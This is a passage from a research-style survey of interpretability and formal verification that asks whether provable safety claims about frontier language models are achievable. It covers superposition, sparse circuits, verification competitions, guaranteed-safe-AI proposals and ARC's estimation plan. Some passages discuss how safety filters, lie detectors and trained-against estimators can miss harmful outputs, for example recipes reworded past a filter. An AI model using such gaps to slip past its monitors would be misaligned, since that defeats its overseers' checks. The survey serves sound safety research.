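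Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a layer of n neurons can store exponentially many features but can compute at most about n²/log n of them. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of feature pairs, with the weights determining which list. Specifying an ordered list of a million pairs from the 50 million possible with 10,000 features takes about 26 million bits, so the weights must contain roughly that much information. Computing every pair is easier because that list has a short description.

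An arbitrary list of millions of functions does not compress, even if each function fits on one line. This is a strong reason to doubt that large models have short complete descriptions, but nobody knows how arbitrary the list of functions is in a real language model.

### What training finds

Researchers have disagreed about whether training produces computation in superposition. In one early example, a network with 50 neurons appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and found that the advantage vanished when they removed the mixing.

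In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing too, and changed how training penalises errors. With the usual squared error, the network computed 50 of the functions perfectly and the other 50 not at all. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well, although its outputs were about a fifth too small. Each input activates 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 inputs.

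This network has a short description despite the sharing, so sharing neurons does not rule one out, at least when all the functions are alike. Listing which neurons each input uses takes a little over 2,000 bits. From this list and three numbers, the researchers rebuilt all 10,000 weights, and the rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the original's. They partly understand the remaining differences. For example, neurons that serve more inputs have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the large input weights.

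Training does not always find a sparse code like this. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to check every pair, and the network learned a simple but fully dense solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output. It does not match the theoretical constructions.

The evidence from large models is indirect. A deep network that computes in superposition has to remove interference between layers, or errors build up. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites work that disturbed the activations of language models and found signs that the models correct errors in particular features. But a feature readable from a layer may still be an accident, since Hänni and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide layers with random weights also make every pair readable.

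Shared weights are probably the best explanation for why language models are hard to describe. The number of different quantities per neuron seems to be a better measure of sharing than the number of tasks, because it better fits both language models and the 432-weight network. That network has only one task, yet the handmade solution tracks ten different maxima.

### Training for fewer connections

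If sharing is the problem, training that discourages sharing should produce networks with shorter descriptions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

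The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when the output of everything else was replaced with its average. They set a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

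The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them, so even in this small circuit the components may also serve other tasks.

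Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to miss the second bracket. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than the pruning test, because it concerned inputs outside the original task. The result also means that the description is partly continuous, since the size of the signal matters.

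Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed width, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model without adding connections makes the circuits smaller and the model better, which supports the idea that crowding makes networks hard to describe. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever reach frontier capabilities. They also chose the three circuits they worked out by hand because those circuits seemed simple.

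To study ordinary models, researchers trained a sparse model together with a dense one and learned to translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. This result is preliminary. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models have a readable explanation, far more than in dense models.

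These experiments are the most direct evidence in this comparison because they change the training while keeping the tasks and the model's overall performance the same. The length of a description therefore depends on both how a network was trained and what it does.

### More than one algorithm can fit

A short description that passes every test may not be the only one that does. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these two methods have different intermediate steps.

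Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, 45,543 in total. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found that both could be matched to the neurons in ways that passed every intervention test, with 159 such matches in total.

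Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once lowered the number, up to about four functions. Spare capacity thus allows more competing explanations, and sharing weights across functions reduces their number, though it probably makes the explanation longer.

XOR is an extreme case because many circuits can fit its four inputs, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. A better objection is that each circuit works only after one deletes the rest of the network. If the intact network contains 85 overlapping circuits, a faithful description should include how they combine.

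Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for the parts they leave out. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each is good enough for predicting and controlling the network. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Restricting the search

The number of algorithms that fit a network also depends on how freely one may translate between the two. The theorem that any network can match any algorithm assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input, so an unrestricted translation can always recover the input.

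One reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model learned a task, the score of linear translations roughly followed its accuracy, while a flexible translation scored nearly 100% throughout. The restriction may not exclude much, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. However, researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

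Another reply is to test the translation on new material. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. They still see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

Even with fixed rules, finding the right circuit can be infeasible. A layer of 512 neurons has 2^512 subsets, and Méloux and colleagues cite proofs by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) that circuit discovery is computationally intractable in general. These proofs concern the hardest networks, so they do not rule out fast methods for the networks that training produces. But a fast method usually can't guarantee that it has found the smallest circuit. The automatic search used by Gao and colleagues left unnecessary nodes that they had to remove by hand.

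The amount of computation a proof requires could serve as a tie-breaker between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that simplicity can mean having few parts, a short description or a short generating program, and that these measures can rank explanations differently. Proof computation gives a more definite comparison, which for permutations favoured the five-vector account over the coset account. It can't distinguish between the explanations of XOR, because checking all four inputs already takes almost no computation. It also can't rank explanations of a large network if leftover noise and interference make every bound vacuous.

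## What a proof about a frontier model would need

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A proof-grade claim about one would cover a whole set of inputs and rest on a proof about the model's actual weights. It requires four things:

1. A formal statement of the property.
2. A set of inputs.
3. A certificate (the written proof) short enough to check.
4. A bound that is not vacuous.

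The cubic proof for the networks that find the largest of four numbers meets all four requirements. Each requirement is hard to meet for the claim that a frontier model never helps anyone make a certain poison.

### Stating the property

No formula separates answers that help someone make a poison from answers that do not. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an oracle that labels each answer harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. With a list of banned words, the property is exact, but a recipe that avoids those words counts as harmless. A classifier recognises more recipes, but it is another neural network, and a proof that relied on it would treat as safe every harmful answer that the classifier mislabels as harmless. A moderator's judgement is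 not a mathematical function, so a proof cannot apply it to answers the moderator has not read.

A claim that a model "never" gives a harmful answer is false under standard sampling, whatever its weights are. Language models usually choose each token at random, with probabilities calculated from the logits, and the standard formula never makes a probability exactly zero. Every possible answer, including the harmful ones, therefore has some chance of appearing. Either the system must discard unlikely tokens, or the claim must be about a probability. Even a probability of one in a million would allow 1,000 harmful answers a day from a model that handles a billion conversations daily.

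Some harms arise only from a combination of answers. Someone could ask ten innocent-looking questions in ten conversations and put the answers together, and a property defined for single answers would not cover this.

### Choosing the inputs

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A machine that had tested 10^20 prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^38.

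A bound on average behaviour, like the accuracy bounds for small networks, would not be enough, because people who want harmful answers choose their prompts to get them. If only one in 10^100 of the 10^5000 possible prompts led to a harmful answer, there would still be 10^4900 such prompts. Restricting the claim to realistic prompts would require a formal definition of "realistic" and would leave out many of the prompts that matter, since the ones that defeat a model's safety training can look very strange.

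Nazeri and colleagues restrict the claim to one fixed prompt. The possible answers still form a tree with a branch for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Their method looks for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Suppose an answer is already harmful after three tokens, which have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5. This branch has a probability of 0.001, so the model gives a harmful answer at least 0.1% of the time. They find such branches by pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. A badly chosen direction wastes time but cannot make the lower bound wrong, because the probabilities come from the unmodified model.

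This proves a lower bound on how harmful a model is, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues estimate one by sampling. If 10,000 sampled answers are all harmless, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.053% on the probability of harm, with 99% confidence. Lowering this bound to one in a billion would take about 5.3 billion harmless samples, and the result would still be a statistical statement about a single prompt.

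### Certificates for "never"

Proving that no prompt leads a model to give a harmful answer is much harder than proving that one does, which only requires showing the prompt and the answer. Complexity theory makes this difference precise for ReLU networks.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Fixing which neurons are on reduces the network to a linear formula, and a standard calculation can then quickly find any violation. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible on/off patterns. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to these patterns rather than to the real-valued inputs. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in an earlier proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for finding violations in every network would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody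 knows how to solve quickly. The problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

It is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(z − x − y) outputs 1 when the condition "x or y or not z" fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron per condition, the outputs sum to zero only when the inputs solve the whole puzzle. Verifying that the sum is never zero therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables and two extra neurons per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1.

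A true "never" claim may have no short proof. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt, for every proof method some true "never" claims about ReLU networks have only very long proofs. Like the results on circuit discovery, this concerns only the hardest networks.

### Keeping the bound useful

Suppose a proof's bound on the error starts at 0.001 and doubles at each of a model's 100 layers. The final bound is 0.001 × 2^100, or about 10^27, which is useless for logits that differ by a few units. To keep the bound below 1, each layer could increase it by no more than about 7%. The true error might stay tiny, because errors can cancel.

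Better bounding methods help. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives tighter limits for transformers than earlier methods, with a larger advantage in deeper networks. But a method would have to reduce the limit's growth at every layer, because removing a factor of 1,000 once would still leave a limit of about 10^24.

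### What verification tools can do

Researchers in neural-network verification build tools to prove such properties automatically, usually without trying to explain the network. In the field's annual competition, each tool has a limited time to prove that a network has a given property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight entrants and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

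In both years, the networks had between about 100 and 138 million weights. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. It passes upper and lower limits from layer to layer. If the final limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example one where a neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each separately.

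A model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times larger than the largest competition network. The tools are even further from handling frontier models than this difference in size suggests, because the sets of inputs also differ.

| Network | Weights | Inputs covered by one proof |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers with a safety certificate | 1,000–4,000 | Every state in a bounded range, given by 2 to 6 numbers |
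| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers describing the aircraft |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to one or more of its 150,528 pixel values |

The proofs cover either a small network with a few inputs whose values vary widely, or a larger network only in the region close to a single input. A claim about a frontier model would have to cover a wide range of inputs to a very large network. The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a step that is easier to verify.

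Memory also limits the size of the network that can be verified. Standard tools have to fit the network and the matrices used to compute its bounds on a single graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The paper adapts methods from model training to spread this load over several processors, which allows larger networks but does not by itself tighten the bounds.

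The tools also make mistakes. In 2026, the tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary can violate a property on one computer but not on another. Anyone relying on a result often has to trust the tool for now, though Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property that a tool claims to have proved.

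### Circuits with guarantees

Verification tools can also test explanations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to find circuits in image classifiers. They fed the same input to the full network and to a copy with only the circuit active, and used the tool to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a set amount for every input in a small region. The table compares this method with the usual one, which tests only sampled inputs.

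| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Proved circuits that hold | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

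The proved circuits were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Most of the latter failed on inputs very close to the ones that had supported them, so explanations tested only on examples should be treated with caution.

It is harder to guarantee that a circuit is as small as possible. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, removing any one of three parts breaks the circuit, but removing a particular two leaves a single part that works on its own. A search that removes one part at a time would stop at three parts and miss the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions, because adding parts to a working circuit then never breaks it.

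These proofs establish which parts of a network matter near certain images, but not what those parts compute. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns circuits in transformers into claims that an automatic solver can check, such as whether a circuit gives the same result as the model on a finite task. This method can prove claims about behaviour when the task has few inputs, but a finite task is a very small part of what people ask a frontier model to do.

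### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part programme that need not begin with the weights. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

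The proof can be about a proposed action. For example, an AI system could propose a plan for a power grid, and a verifier could check that no line would be overloaded. Nobody would need to know how the network came up with the plan. *Provably Safe AI*, a FAR.AI talk, argues for making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as companies cannot sell drugs without them.

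Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, a prover would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, says one proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

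This objection is stronger for some properties than for others. A proof that no answer helps anyone make a poison would need a world model that predicts which instructions work and what a reader could do with them. Power grids are a much better case, because engineers already have equations for them. The verification competition includes networks that plan power flows, with properties such as whether each line stays within its limits. A proof would still depend on the equations and the data about the grid, but engineers can test both.

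### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It plans instead to make a mechanistic estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour and train the model to lower that estimate. In principle, such an estimate could reveal a danger that has not appeared in any sample.

This replaces the certificate and the bound with an estimate, but it still requires a formal property and a description of the inputs. ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, and has spent little time recently on defining one. Training a model to lower the estimate is also risky, because it could move the model towards dangerous behaviour that the estimator overlooks. ARC therefore wants an estimator that remains reliable during such training, which is much harder to achieve than accuracy on average.

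In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano presents the plan as a backup. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to have months or years, rather than decades, to find another approach, so he wants to do some of the work in advance.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first and measure progress on a proxy task. Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that full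 understanding is still worth pursuing, and that researchers are making steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

A pragmatic project can succeed without meeting any of the four requirements. A detector that catches 95% of a model's lies in tests would be useful, even if nobody could prove anything about the other 5%. The ambitious programme comes closer to proof, but it still usually relies on interventions on sampled inputs, and that kind of evidence often failed for the image circuits.

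Christiano's view falls between these positions. He thinks interpretability strong enough to train against would resemble ARC's plan, but that ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Pragmatic methods can help with current models, while a complete explanation would be far more valuable but may come too late or not at all.

### What stronger provers change

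AI is already making verification easier. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors.

But if the shortest proof that a model is safe has 10^30 steps, even a better prover cannot write it out. How much provers can help depends on the gap between the shortest proof anyone has found and the shortest that exists, and nobody knows this gap for a large network. It may be wide. For networks that find the largest of four numbers, people made the proof millions of times shorter by finding a better argument. But if a network's errors cancel for no reason that can be stated briefly, there may be no such argument to find.

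This limit has two partial workarounds. Adding axioms can shorten some proofs enormously, although nothing suggests that missing axioms are the obstacle here. Cryptographic techniques can make the result of a long computation quick to check, but someone has to do the computation first, and no one can run a model on 10^5000 prompts.

### Proving the software instead

Researchers have had more success proving properties of software that models write or repair. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to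 a set size. Work of this kind used to take years, and verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

| Requirement | Software library | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No memory errors | No help with a given harm |
| Inputs | All inputs up to a set size | All prompts up to a set length |
| Certificate | Can follow the structure of the code | No short one known |
| Bound | Exact, since an error is either possible or not | Gets looser with every layer |

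The main difference between proving something about a program and about a trained network is that the program's code is already a compact discrete description of what it does. For a trained network, someone would have to find such a description first and then prove that the network follows it. A program can also have too many possible inputs to test, since there are about 10^2408 inputs of 1,000 bytes. But if it reads its input in a loop, a proof can show that one pass through the loop is safe and leaves the program ready for the next, which covers inputs of every length.

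Users can rely on these proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program checks them. But a verified library does not limit what a model writes in its next reply. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software, but says that this does not replace work on AI safety. It also says that building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

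### Smaller claims

A proof could cover one component of a model, for example by showing that an MLP layer's output stays within certain limits whenever its input does. Such proofs can be combined only if the limits proved for each layer's output fit within those assumed for the next layer's input. If the limits are even slightly too wide at each step, the errors compound as before. A proof about a single component is most useful when the property depends on that component alone, but "never helps make a poison" depends on the whole model.

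Another option is to train a simpler network for the purpose. The competition includes filters with about 4,000 weights that detect certain kinds of sentences, such as medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers then generate rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around all the resulting points, and use the tools to try to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rewording could fall outside the box.

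Making a network easier to verify also tends to reduce its accuracy. The 2026 competition used image classifiers trained to keep their answers under small changes to the pixels. One classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images its answer was provably correct under every permitted change. For a network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The main drawback of sparse training is the extra computation it requires.

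The third option is to verify a program around the model instead of the model itself. A few lines of code can guarantee that a system never makes a payment above $100, whatever the model outputs, provided that every payment goes through that code. A similar program could guarantee that no answer flagged by a filter reaches the user. Both proofs could be short, and neither would require any knowledge of the weights. The first proof establishes the payment limit itself, but the second would rule out giving the user the poison recipe only if the filter recognised it in every language, paraphrase and code.
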